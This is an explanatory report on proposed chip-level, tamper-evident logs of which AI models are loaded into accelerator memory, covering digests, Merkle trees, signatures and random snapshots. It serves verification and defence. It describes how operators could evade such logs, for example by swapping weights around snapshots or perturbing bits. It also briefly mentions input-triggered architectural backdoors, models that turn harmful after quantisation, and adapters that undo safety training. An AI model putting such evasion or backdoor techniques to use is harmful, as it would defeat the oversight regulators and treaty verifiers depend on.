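# Tamper-evident hardware logs of the models loaded on AI chips: how they would work and what they could prove

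## What a record of loaded models is meant to prove

A tamper-evident log of loaded models is a proposed tool for checking how companies and governments use AI. The chips that run AI models would keep a signed list of every model loaded into their memory and when it was loaded. An outside party, such as a regulator or the other side of a treaty, could later compare the list with what the chips' owner had declared. "Tamper-evident" means that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, whereas "tamper-proof" would mean that nobody could interfere at all. Nobody has built the whole tool, but data-centre chips already include many of its parts for other purposes.

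### How a model gets into a chip

A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the code that runs them. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*. They run on accelerators, which are data-centre chips specialised for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory, called device memory.

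When a model is idle, its weights are files in storage. To start the model, a host computer, which is an ordinary server with a general-purpose processor, reads the files into its own memory and sends them over a PCIe link to the accelerator's device memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so it is split into parts called shards, with each chip holding one. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Jalapeño AI ASIC unpacked* (2026), OpenAI's Jalapeño accelerator has 216 GB of device memory, and a model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 GB even at four bits per weight, so that model would need at least three of these chips.

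Anyone who wants to know which models a chip ran can watch one place, its device memory, because the chip computes on what is in that memory and the weights must therefore be loaded there. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), who reconstructed the security design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU by experiment in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, point out that code and data must end up there unencrypted at run time, even if the system encrypts them everywhere along the way. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on clusters, treats model weights as staying in GPU memory for as long as the computing process lasts. Keeping them there is faster, because a language model needs its weights again for every piece of text it produces, and Jalapeño can read its device memory at up to 15.4 terabytes per second, far faster than any link to a host. An operator can keep some weights on the host and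 stream them in as needed, but this is much slower, and the streamed weights still pass through device memory.

### The two sides

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper on enforcing rules about AI training. The prover operates the chips and wants to show that it follows the rules, and the verifier wants to find out whether it does. Shavit considers two settings. In one, a government oversees companies within its borders and can fine or prosecute them. In the other, states check one another, as Russia and the United States did under the START treaties, which included random inspections of Russian missiles.

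Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption makes the verifier's task easier, because the log only has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating. The prover can't escape detection by refusing to cooperate, since Shavit treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies the same idea to models in use, with an adversary who misreports some percentage of a large volume of computation. The assumption fails for a state that no longer minds being caught, or that expects to achieve its goal before the inspectors arrive. A log would do little to deter that state, though it might still give warning.

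The chip's owner may be the attacker, whereas in ordinary computer security the owner of a machine wants its protections to work. Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its built-in protections, and relies on later physical inspection to find the damage.

### Digests, signatures and the root of trust

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is a single word or half a terabyte of weights. The same input always gives the same digest, and even a tiny change to the input gives an entirely different one. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, the system hashes the weights once at start-up, and a verifier compares the result with the digest it expects. A log can therefore identify a model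 without containing its weights, which may be the prover's most valuable secret. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a digest. So if a log entry holds the digest *h* = *H*(*w*), where *H* is the hash function and *w* the weights, and the verifier later asks for the weights behind *h*, the prover can produce only *w*. A load record is an entry of this kind that also identifies the chip whose memory held the weights and the time from which it held them.

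A digital signature ties a log entry to its source. The signer has a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If somebody alters the message afterwards, the check fails. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, but not that the message is true or that the signer never signed anything else. Every signature in a log can be valid even if entries are missing, so another part of the design has to ensure completeness, meaning that every load is recorded.

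All this depends on the private key staying private, because a prover who could copy it out of a chip could sign any history. The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds the secret and that the chip's other security claims depend on. In the H100, as Gu and colleagues describe it, NVIDIA burns a unique key into fuses during manufacture, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. The chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware (its built-in low-level software) to derive another key for signing reports, and a chain of certificates links the chip to NVIDIA. Two existing features rely on a root of trust. Secure boot lets the chip start only with firmware that an approved party has signed. Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it runs, which a remote party can check. The verifier must also trust the manufacturer,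 and Shavit notes that a chipmaker colluding with the prover could write firmware with a hidden way to switch logging off.

### Four claims about past deployment

The broadest claim a verifier may want to check is that only approved models ran. The prover would file a model registry, a list of the digests of its declared models, and assert that its chips ran nothing else. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the "deployment of only whitelisted models" among its goals, though the system it describes would gather evidence from network cables rather than from the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states might want this because they may agree to deploy powerful models widely only after somebody has evaluated the risks to international security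 and found them manageable.

An evaluation is of little use if the company then runs a different model, so a verifier may also want to check that the deployed model is the one that was evaluated. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit and then switches to another model, which its customers cannot see. The standard remedy is a commitment, a published value that binds the company to a single model without revealing it. A commitment establishes which model the auditors examined, but it does not show that the same model is answering customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists lying about which model is deployed as one of the attacks a deployer might make.

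A third claim is that a named model did not run between two dates. A regulator that has suspended a model after an accident would want to know this, as would a state whose rival has promised to shelve one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses how a separate guarantee processor, sealed in with the AI chip, might support such "negative claims" by accounting for the chip's computation.

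The last claim is that a model was in internal use before its release. This matters wherever legal duties begin when a model is used rather than when it is sold. According to Ansari, the EU's AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but how those duties would work while a model is running remains undeveloped.

These claims require different evidence. A single genuine, dated entry can establish that a model was loaded before its release. Establishing that a model never ran requires a log that is complete and covers every chip on which the model could have run. A load record also doesn't show what a model was used for, since a one-hour safety test and a month of service to the company's own staff can begin with identical entries.

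### Why outsiders cannot settle them

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November, that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some internal uses are already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematics problems. But outsiders know of these cases because someone announced a result or talked to a reporter, and they have no way to list the cases that nobody disclosed.

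*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers of a cloud service have no guarantee that the intended model produced the answers they receive. They cannot feasibly rerun a large model themselves, and full cryptographic proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. The paper proposes a sampling method that cuts the proving time to milliseconds. But such proofs cover only the queries someone submits for checking, so they cannot reveal a second model running in the same building to which no customer has access.

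Satellite images and power records do not help much either. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers such one-sided methods useful for tracking another state's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and electricity, but of limited use for rules about particular computations. Two sets of weights of the same size and design would look much the same in satellite images. Readings from the chips themselves would be more relevant, but whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026).

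The remaining evidence comes from people. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, and Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers and staff interviews among their layers of verification. An employee can expose a violation, but employees' silence is much weaker evidence that none occurred, since it depends on how many knew and how loyal they are.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US reporting rule, since revoked, started at 10²⁶. Ansari finds that neither rule places any obligation on the computation used to run a model after training.

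### Where the idea came from

Shavit's 2023 proposal was about training. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in a chip's device memory, and inspectors would match the snapshots against the prover's records of its training runs. The same chips also do other work, which the system would have to recognise or exempt. In a footnote on this problem, Shavit called models in use a "particularly straightforward" case, because firmware could snapshot their weights and inspectors could check them afterwards in a similar way, but the paper did not develop the idea.

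Later papers discuss the idea, mostly briefly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from MIRI, lists "on-chip weight logging", credits Shavit and estimates that it is one to five years away. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sketches a "model ledger" for a different purpose, detecting weight theft. The server hashes each model as it loads it and checks the hash against the ledger, and a trusted logging device could sign the hashes.

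The closest match is "model tenancy ledger attestation", which Harack and colleagues describe in a single appendix paragraph. The hardware would write a fingerprint and a timestamp to permanent memory every time it loaded a model, and a verifier could read the list remotely or on site. Shavit's scheme takes only occasional snapshots, which suit training runs that last for weeks. Its worked example assumes one per chip every ten days on average, so it would usually miss a model loaded for an afternoon. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether anything other than the chip's private key could secure such a ledger.

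### What chips on sale record today

No accelerator on sale in December 2026 keeps such a log, as far as manufacturers' documentation and independent analyses disclose. Monfared and colleagues state that even high-end chips such as the H100 have no built-in sealed logging. The H100's attestation report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration, and Gu and colleagues mention no record of a model's weights. NVIDIA says GPU attestation is meant to prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

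Newer products extend this approach but cover the same things. NVIDIA's talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) was about attesting a whole Vera Rubin rack, with dozens of GPUs, processors and switches, as one system. TRACE, an open standard that OPAQUE (2026) announced in August with AMD, Intel and others, defines a format for hardware-backed evidence of what software ran and under which policies, but it does not make an accelerator keep such a record.

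Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models inside hardware-protected enclaves, explains that attestation measures a machine's state at launch, not while it is running. Its software scheme, Modelwrap, addresses this by publishing a commitment to the weights, binding it to the server and letting the customer's own device check that the server uses those weights. This comes close to proving that a service runs the promised model, but only if the operator has chosen to adopt the scheme. Modelwrap also doesn't record what else the chips have held.

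For a working check, the parties need a digest that reliably identifies a model and a way to compute it as the weights enter the chip's memory. The log must stay complete, and a remote verifier must be able to confirm that a real chip produced it. The verifier then compares the log with the prover's declarations and examines a sample of chips for signs of tampering. Throughout, the parties must choose between trusting the prover's chips for this work and placing monitors outside them.

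## Choosing a digest that identifies a model

The parties first have to agree on what the chip will hash. The same weights can be split into different files, stored in a different order or spread over a different number of chips, and each arrangement gives different bytes and so a different digest. A good hashing method gives a model the same digest however the operator arranges the weights, and lets each chip compute its own part of the digest.

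### Files, tensors or memory

The simplest choice is to hash the files on disk. Companies that publish models already do this, and anyone with a copy of the files can repeat it with standard tools. But the digests change with the file format, and websites that distribute models may offer the same model in several formats, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. An operator can also hash one file and load another. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar problem, in which an attacker alters the weights after the host's processor has checked them and before the GPU uses them.

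Hashing each tensor separately gives digests that stay the same when somebody repackages the weights into other files, provided that everyone follows the same rule for turning a tensor into bytes. A tensor is a block of numbers with a fixed shape, such as the weight matrix of one layer, and a large language model has hundreds of them. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking the results of neural networks, sorts the tensors by name, then hashes each one's raw bytes together with its number format, shape and stride (the spacing of its entries in memory).

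The best evidence of what a chip ran is in its device memory, but a digest of the whole memory would rarely be the same twice. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain in *Sentry* that software such as PyTorch puts each tensor wherever it finds free space, so a model's layers are scattered across the memory. The memory also holds working data that changes with every request. Sentry uses PyTorch's own list of tensors to find each one and hashes the tensors inside the GPU. The digests were identical on four types of NVIDIA GPU. However, Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the software is honest, and a verifier cannot assume that of a prover.

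The most useful digest for a load record covers the tensors in a fixed order and form but uses the bytes in device memory. The verifier can then compute in advance the matching digest from the declared files.

### Combining many digests into one

SHA-256 processes its input in sequence, which is slow for a large model. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, hashing a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute, so one of 70 billion would take eight or nine minutes at the same rate. A single SHA-256 digest also requires all the weights in one place, but no one chip holds them all.

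A Merkle tree solves both problems by combining the digests of many small pieces into one. Take a model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, which comes to 140 GB, or 17.5 GB on each of eight chips. Operators commonly split such a model by cutting every large matrix into eight slices and giving each chip one slice of every matrix. No chip then holds a whole matrix, so the tree has to start from the slices:

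1. The prover sorts the tensors by name, cuts each large one into eight slices and puts the slices into eight groups, one per chip. Small tensors that every chip keeps in full go into all eight groups.
2. Each chip cuts its group into blocks and hashes every block. With Sentry's default block of 8,192 bytes, that makes about 2.1 million blocks per chip.
3. The chip joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number. It repeats this until it has one digest for its whole shard. The eight chips together produce *h*₁ to *h*₈.
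4. The prover combines the eight shard digests in the same way, into four, then two, then one. The last digest is the root, *r*, which identifies the whole model.

If ‖ means joining two digests end to end, the last step is:

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and likewise *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈
*h*₁₂₃₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄), and likewise *h*₅₆₇₈
*r* = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈)

Suppose chip 3 signs its shard digest, *h*₃. The prover gives the verifier three more digests, *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈, totaling 96 bytes. The verifier hashes *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, hashes *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get *h*₁₂₃₄, hashes *h*₁₂₃₄ with *h*₅₆₇₈, and checks that the result matches *r* in the model registry. The prover can't invent supporting digests that make a shard from outside the model fit, because that would require finding two inputs with the same digest. Chip 3 needs no data from the other chips, and the verifier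 needs no weights. But the check shows only that chip 3 held its eighth of the model. To show that the whole model was loaded, the verifier needs signed digests for all eight shards.

Spoczynski and Melara propose joining the shard hashes from several GPUs in one tree, much like the design described here. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning and inference that uses a flatter tree. The accelerator hashes fixed-size chunks of a tensor in parallel, and the CPU then hashes the list of results. Gan and Ghodsi, hashing in parallel on an A100 GPU, computed a SHA-256 tree over GPT2-XL about 52 times as fast as a CPU-based baseline. GPT2-XL, the largest model they tested, has only 1.6 billion parameters.

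### What happens when the model changes

The operator of the 70-billion-parameter model might now move it to four chips, or store it at one byte per weight to save memory (a form of quantisation). The operator might also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. A common type adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing matrix. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, which has 67 million weights, an adapter of this type with an inner width of 16 has 262,144 weights, or 0.4% as many. The operator can keep the adapter separate in memory or add it into the main weights.

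| Change | Main weights per chip | Shard digests | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 GB | *h*₁ to *h*₈ | *r* |
| Four chips instead of eight | 35 GB | *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆, *h*₇₈ | *r* |
| One byte per weight | 8.75 GB | All eight new | New |
| Adapter, kept separate | 17.5 GB | *h*₁ to *h*₈, plus the adapter's own | *r*, plus the adapter's own |
| Adapter, added into the weights | 17.5 GB | All eight new | New |
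| One bit changed on chip 3 | 17.5 GB | New *h*₃, the other seven unchanged | New |

Moving to four chips doesn't change the root because each chip now holds two neighbouring groups, and their combined digest was already in the tree. A plain hash of each chip's shard would have given four new digests. If the operator instead gave each chip consecutive complete layers, the root would still be *r*, but each chip would hold pieces from all eight groups and the proof would need many more supporting digests.

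If a single bit changes, someone who has the old and new trees can also find the 8,192-byte block containing it in about 25 steps, by following the mismatches down from the root.

### Identity without similarity

A new digest shows that the weights have changed, but not by how much. If one byte changes, as in the example, a verifier who looks up the new digest finds no known model that matches. The result would be the same if the prover had fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on new data, to help design weapons.

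A tree carries a little more information than a single digest. If a developer retrains a few layers and freezes the rest, the frozen layers keep their digests, and Gan and Ghodsi offer per-layer digests for this kind of audit. But a prover could easily hide the resemblance by changing the last bit of one weight in every 4,096. This would alter every 8,192-byte block, and the model would behave almost exactly as before.

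This matters most for the claim that a named model did not run between two dates. Even in a complete log, the absence of the model's digest shows only that nobody loaded that exact copy. To detect a slightly altered copy, the verifier must be able to account for every digest in the log. The registry must therefore cover every legitimate variant, and there may be many. Spoczynski and Melara describe an operator with thousands of fine-tuned versions, several quantised ones, regional adaptations and experimental configurations.

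### Remedies and their costs

Quantisation is a calculation that a verifier can repeat. The prover registers the digests of the original and quantised models, along with the conversion program and its settings. The verifier reruns the program on the original and checks that the output has the registered digest. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an internet standards draft that expired in October, proposes a signed record with the digests of the original, the result and the program, along with the rounding error in each layer.

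To rerun the conversion, the verifier needs the original weights. The prover will want to keep these secret, so the conversion has to run on a trusted cluster, a small isolated set of computers that both sides accept. The conversion program must also produce exactly the same bits each time. Simple rounding does, but some methods adjust the rounding using sample text. The verifier would then need the same text and settings, and perhaps the same kind of hardware. The error figures in Sharif's record are quicker to read, but they are unverified claims by the prover until somebody recomputes them.

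A successful rerun shows where the converted model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. Sharif describes an attack in which a model seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantisation, and cites a success rate of 88.7%. An evaluator who tested only the original would miss this, so a verifier concerned with safety would also want tests of the converted version.

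Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat because the same code and data can produce different weights each time, as *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out. The paper's proof of concept used a trusted platform module, a security chip found in most servers, to tie fine-tuned weights to the code and data that produced them. It required Microsoft's Azure cloud and publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. A verifier could learn from such a record how the prover made a new model, but the model would still need its own registry entry and evaluation.

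The same weights can be packaged and laid out in different ways, so the digest needs a canonical format that fixes the order of the tensors, their number format, the block size and the shape of the tree. Without one, even honest parties can compute different digests for the same weights. Sentry has three ways of building its tree, which group the blocks differently, so the same weights can have a different root under each.

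A canonical format can make a model run slower or need more memory. Software that runs models often merges or rearranges matrices to speed up the arithmetic, and the operator would have to forgo these changes or have the chip restore the standard order before hashing. When Gan and Ghodsi copied the tensors of GPT2-XL into one continuous block, the copy took another 8.6 GB, as much as the model. Hashing them in place took only 54 MB extra. In the example above, a full copy would take 17.5 GB more on each chip, although rearranging one tensor at a time would need far less. No canonical format can reverse quantisation, because rounding destroys information.

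The registry can list a base model and its adapter separately, and the chip can log each under its own digest. The verifier then recognises the base model whatever adapter the operator attaches to it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* instead measures the base model and its adapter together. This identifies the exact combination, but every new pairing looks like a new model to the verifier.

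Separate entries for adapters make the log longer, since a server may swap adapters from one request to the next. The parties also can't simply exempt loads below a certain size from logging, because an adapter of a few hundred megabytes can undo a model's safety training. The registry has to list the permitted combinations of base model and adapter, because two that were approved separately may behave differently together.

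### What the weights leave out

Two services with identical weights can behave differently. A model also needs code that defines how its tensors fit together, and a tokenizer, which turns text into the model's numerical input. The operator usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions placed before the user's text, and often adds filters and tools such as web search. In its 2025 announcement of a model-signing library, Google warned of "architectural backdoors", new behaviours that an attacker builds into a model to be triggered only by specific inputs.

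Some designs cover part of this. *TAO* uses one Merkle tree for the model's weights and another for its structure. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a system that produces a signed statement for each answer, linking the system prompt, the input, the output and the measurement of the weights.

An accelerator's own log could not easily cover the whole deployed system, because the tokenizer and the filters usually run on the host and the system prompt reaches device memory only as part of each request. This gap doesn't matter to a verifier checking only whether certain weights were in use before their release. Checking whether the deployed system is the one that evaluators tested also requires evidence from the host.

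### How developers sign models today

Developers who publish models have begun to sign a model's files together as a set. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), working with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a signing library built on Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the standard format for the signatures.

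Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how the library hashes each file in the model's folder with SHA-256 or BLAKE2, and can hash a large file in pieces. It lists every file's path and digest in a manifest, then signs the whole manifest and stores the signature in a separate file. The manifest can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting the configuration file from a signed model made verification fail, although the weights were intact. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that developers can compute a single root digest from the manifest, so that other documents can use it to refer to the model.

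Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that developers publish the result through Sigstore's own service. The service issues a certificate that ties the signature to the developer's identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public transparency log, which also uses a Merkle tree. A company that watches the log can spot a model a rogue insider has signed in its name. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

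Model signing doesn't solve the problem of variants, since the Coalition for Secure AI requires a new signature for every fine-tuned or quantised version. Signing protects customers if someone tampers with an honest developer's files, but it doesn't stop a prover from signing one model and running another. The signature also covers files rather than device memory. The Coalition recommends checking it just before the model is loaded from disk into memory, which still leaves a gap between the check and the moment the chip starts work.

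A verifier could still build the registry on these manifests. A trusted cluster would read the signed files once, check them against the manifest and compute the root of the tensor tree. The registry entry would link the root to the files, the tokenizer, the parent model and any permitted adapters. A prover with unreleased models would keep its entries out of the public log, and could register commitments to hide the digests as well.

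### The fields of a load record

Because the registry holds these descriptions, the load record can be short. Sharif's draft includes a deployment record with a model name, a digest of the weights, a hardware attestation and a time, but the operator's deployment process would produce it. A load record should instead rest as far as possible on what the chip itself can measure. For chip 3 in the example, it might look like this:

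| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Certificate of chip 3 | Ties the load to one accelerator |
| Format version | Canonical format 1, SHA-256 | Lets the verifier repeat the calculation |
| Shard digest | *h*₃ | Identifies the weights |
| Position | Third of eight | Places the digest in the tree |
| Size | 17.5 GB | Shows how much memory the digest covers |
| Time | Start of the load, with a later entry for its end | Dates the deployment |
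| Entry number | 4,182 | Helps to reveal missing entries |
| Firmware digest | Digest of the chip's current firmware | Identifies the code that took the measurement |
| Signature | Made with the chip's private key | Protects all the other fields |

The prover's software has to supply the position, because the chip can't determine from the bytes alone which part of a model it holds. A false position would not help the prover, since the digests would no longer combine to a registered root. An adapter gets a record with the same fields, and the times show which base model was in memory with it. To find the model's name, which the records omit, the verifier collects the eight records for the same period, combines their digests into *r* and looks up *r* in the registry.

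## Capturing the weights as they enter the chip's memory

To fill in the shard digest of a load record, code must hash the same weight bytes that the chip uses. That code can run on the host just before the weights are copied to the chip, on the chip just after the copy, or on the chip at random moments while the model is in memory.

| When the hashing happens | What it covers | What the verifier must trust | What it misses |
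|---|---|---|---|
| On the host, before the copy | The weights about to go to the chip | The host's processor, the loading software and the link to the chip | Loads by any other route, and later changes on the chip |
| On the chip, after the copy | The bytes in a chosen part of device memory | The chip's firmware, key and manufacturer | Weights elsewhere in memory, and later changes |
| On the chip, at random times | The bytes in a chosen part of device memory at that moment | The same, plus the chip's source of randomness | Weights elsewhere in memory, and most short loads on a few chips |

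### Hashing on the host

The host already handles the files, so it is the easiest place to hash them. But the prover controls the host, so the hashing software must be protected from the prover. Some server processors can do this by running the software in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the host cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes NVIDIA's version of confidential computing, which extends this protection to the GPU. The system encrypts the PCIe link, and the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, so the prover cannot swap the weights on their way to the chip.

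*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes measuring software of this kind, built on an Intel server processor and an H100. The software reads a model from disk into the virtual machine's protected memory before hashing it, so the prover cannot change the file between the two steps. With a 15 GB copy of the Llama-3.1-8B model, hashing the inputs and outputs took about 27 seconds, almost all of it for the model. A job with a single prompt therefore took 43 seconds instead of 15, while a session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227.

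The system produces evidence about a job when somebody requests it. The same operator could start the GPU with other software, which would leave no record. To prevent this, the chip would have to accept weights only from an approved loader, even when they arrive by direct transfer. Gan and Ghodsi point out that NVIDIA's GPUDirect can move a model from storage or another GPU into device memory without passing it through the host's processor. Hashing on the host would miss such a transfer, and banning the feature would slow loading.

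The verifier must also trust a second chip, often from a second manufacturer. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024. Chantasantitam and colleagues' threat model excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the memory bus or swapping the GPU. A prover who owns the building could attempt both, so a verifier would also need to inspect the machines.

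### Hashing on the chip after loading

The chip's own firmware can hash the weights regardless of how they arrived, because it reads them where the chip will use them. It also needs no decryption key, because the weights are unencrypted in device memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that even in confidential mode, the hardware only restricts who may read that memory, since decrypting the weights at every access would be too slow.

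Nobody has published firmware that does this. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry comes closest, but it is an ordinary program, which a prover could alter.

The firmware would need a rule for deciding when a load is complete, because the host reserves memory, sends the model's tensors in many separate transfers and then starts the programs that compute with them. One possible rule is that the operator announces when a load has ended, and the firmware runs no program that uses those weights until it has hashed them. This works only if the firmware can recognise a program that uses weights.

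The chip must also run the approved firmware the whole time. If it booted that firmware only for inspections, its log would still look clean. Baker and colleagues suggest several checks, including a hardware counter that can only go up and that advances on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. Another check is to send the chip requests at random times and require a quick, signed response about its firmware.

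### Shavit's random snapshots

Shavit's scheme does not need to notice a load at all. The firmware looks at whatever is in memory at a random moment:

1. At every clock cycle there is a very small probability that the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. The chip copies the part of device memory that holds its shard, *ω*, to the host, which saves the copy in the prover's own long-term storage.
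3. The firmware computes the digest *h* = *H*(*ω*), using a hash function that both sides have agreed on.
4. The firmware either keeps *h* on the chip, in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs *h* with the chip's private key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it uses the server, the chip stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.
5. Later, the verifier asks the prover for the shard behind *h*, and only the original *ω* will match.

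Keeping the digests on the chip suits a data centre with no outside connection, but an inspector has to reach the chip to read them. Sending them to a server gives the verifier every digest at once but requires a permanent link out of the building. In both cases the weights stay with the prover.

The timing must be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot and restore the real ones afterwards. Shavit models the snapshots as a Poisson process, in which the chance of one in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one happened, so a prover who has just seen a snapshot can't count on any time before the next. If the verifier's server chose the moments instead, its signal would have to travel through the prover's network, and Shavit notes that the prover could swap the weights before passing the signal on.

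If a chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average and holds a model for *t* days, the probability of at least one snapshot in that time is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*ft*)

Shavit's worked example uses *f* = 0.1. One chip that holds a model for a day is then caught with probability 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. For an hour, *ft* is only 0.1/24, and the probability is 0.4%. With *n* chips that take their snapshots independently, the exponent becomes −*nft*:

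| Time in memory | One chip | Eight chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.4% | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| One day | 9.5% | 55.1% | Over 99.9% |
| One week | 50.3% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 days | 95.0% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the verifier sees every snapshot, and they would be lower if it read the logs of only a sample of chips. At this rate, snapshots would almost certainly reveal a service that ran on a thousand chips for even an hour, but they would usually miss a suspended model that a few employees used for an afternoon on one eight-chip server.

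When the firmware records every load, as in the ledger that Harack and colleagues describe, a model used for a minute leaves an entry just as one used for a month does. But a prover who finds one way to load weights without triggering a record can use it every time, whereas nobody can predict when a snapshot will be taken. A chip could both record loads and take snapshots. If a snapshot then included a digest with no matching load record, the verifier would know that something had entered memory unrecorded.

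Step 2 includes a copy of the weights because training soon overwrites them. A deployed model doesn't change, so the prover already has its files, and the digest alone is enough if the model is registered. The prover would have to keep the weights for later examination only if the digest were unregistered.

### What hashing costs

A hash has to read every byte at least once, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it can run. The RTX A6000, the workstation GPU on which Gan and Ghodsi ran most of their tests, reads its memory at 768 GB per second. Reading the 17.5 GB shard from the earlier example at that speed takes 23 milliseconds. It would take about one millisecond on OpenAI's Jalapeño, which has a bandwidth of 15.4 TB per second.

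Real hashing is slower because it also needs a lot of arithmetic. Gan and Ghodsi took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL (8.6 GB) on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Their largest GPU speed-up for Merkle trees was 269-fold, for the same model with SHA3. If the 26 seconds also refers to SHA3, the GPU processed about 89 GB per second.

| Method | Speed | Time for a 17.5 GB shard |
|---|---|---|
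| CPU, from Gan and Ghodsi's slowest result | 0.33 GB/s | 53 seconds |
| CPU, from Chantasantitam and colleagues | 0.55 GB/s | 32 seconds |
| GPU, from Gan and Ghodsi's largest Merkle-tree speed-up | 89 GB/s | 0.2 seconds |
| Limit set by the same GPU's memory | 768 GB/s | 0.02 seconds |

A host hashing all eight shards one after another at the speed of Chantasantitam and colleagues' system would need more than four minutes. Eight GPUs hashing in parallel would finish in about 0.2 seconds, a negligible delay for a model that stays loaded for days.

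The fast figure depends on using the chip's main cores, and Shavit also says that hashing adds little overhead only if the firmware can use them. The small security processor inside a GPU would take much longer. To use the main cores safely, the firmware has to stop the operator's programs and protect its own hashing program while it runs. That protection needs care on NVIDIA GPUs. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that their device memory has no setting that marks a region as data and prevents the chip from running it as code. Other accelerators may have no suitable cores. Gan and Ghodsi write that specialised chips such as Google's TPUs have to rely on the host's CPU for this kind of check, so a fast version might require a hashing circuit in the next generation of hardware.

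Snapshots cause more delay in training than in deployment, because chips in a training run work in step, and when one freezes the others may have to wait. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips with 17.5 GB of weights each, and a snapshot takes 0.2 seconds to hash and 0.35 seconds to copy to the host at an assumed 50 GB per second. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the run pauses 1,000 times a day and loses about nine minutes, or 0.6% of its time.

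To catch a one-hour load on a single chip with 90% probability, each chip would have to take about 55 snapshots a day. In the training run, each day's snapshots would require three and a half days of pauses, so the run would hardly advance. An eight-chip server that answers customers could sustain this rate, because it would need no copies and hashing would stop it for only about 90 seconds a day. A verifier could therefore demand frequent snapshots of deployed models and occasional ones of training runs, if it could tell the two apart.

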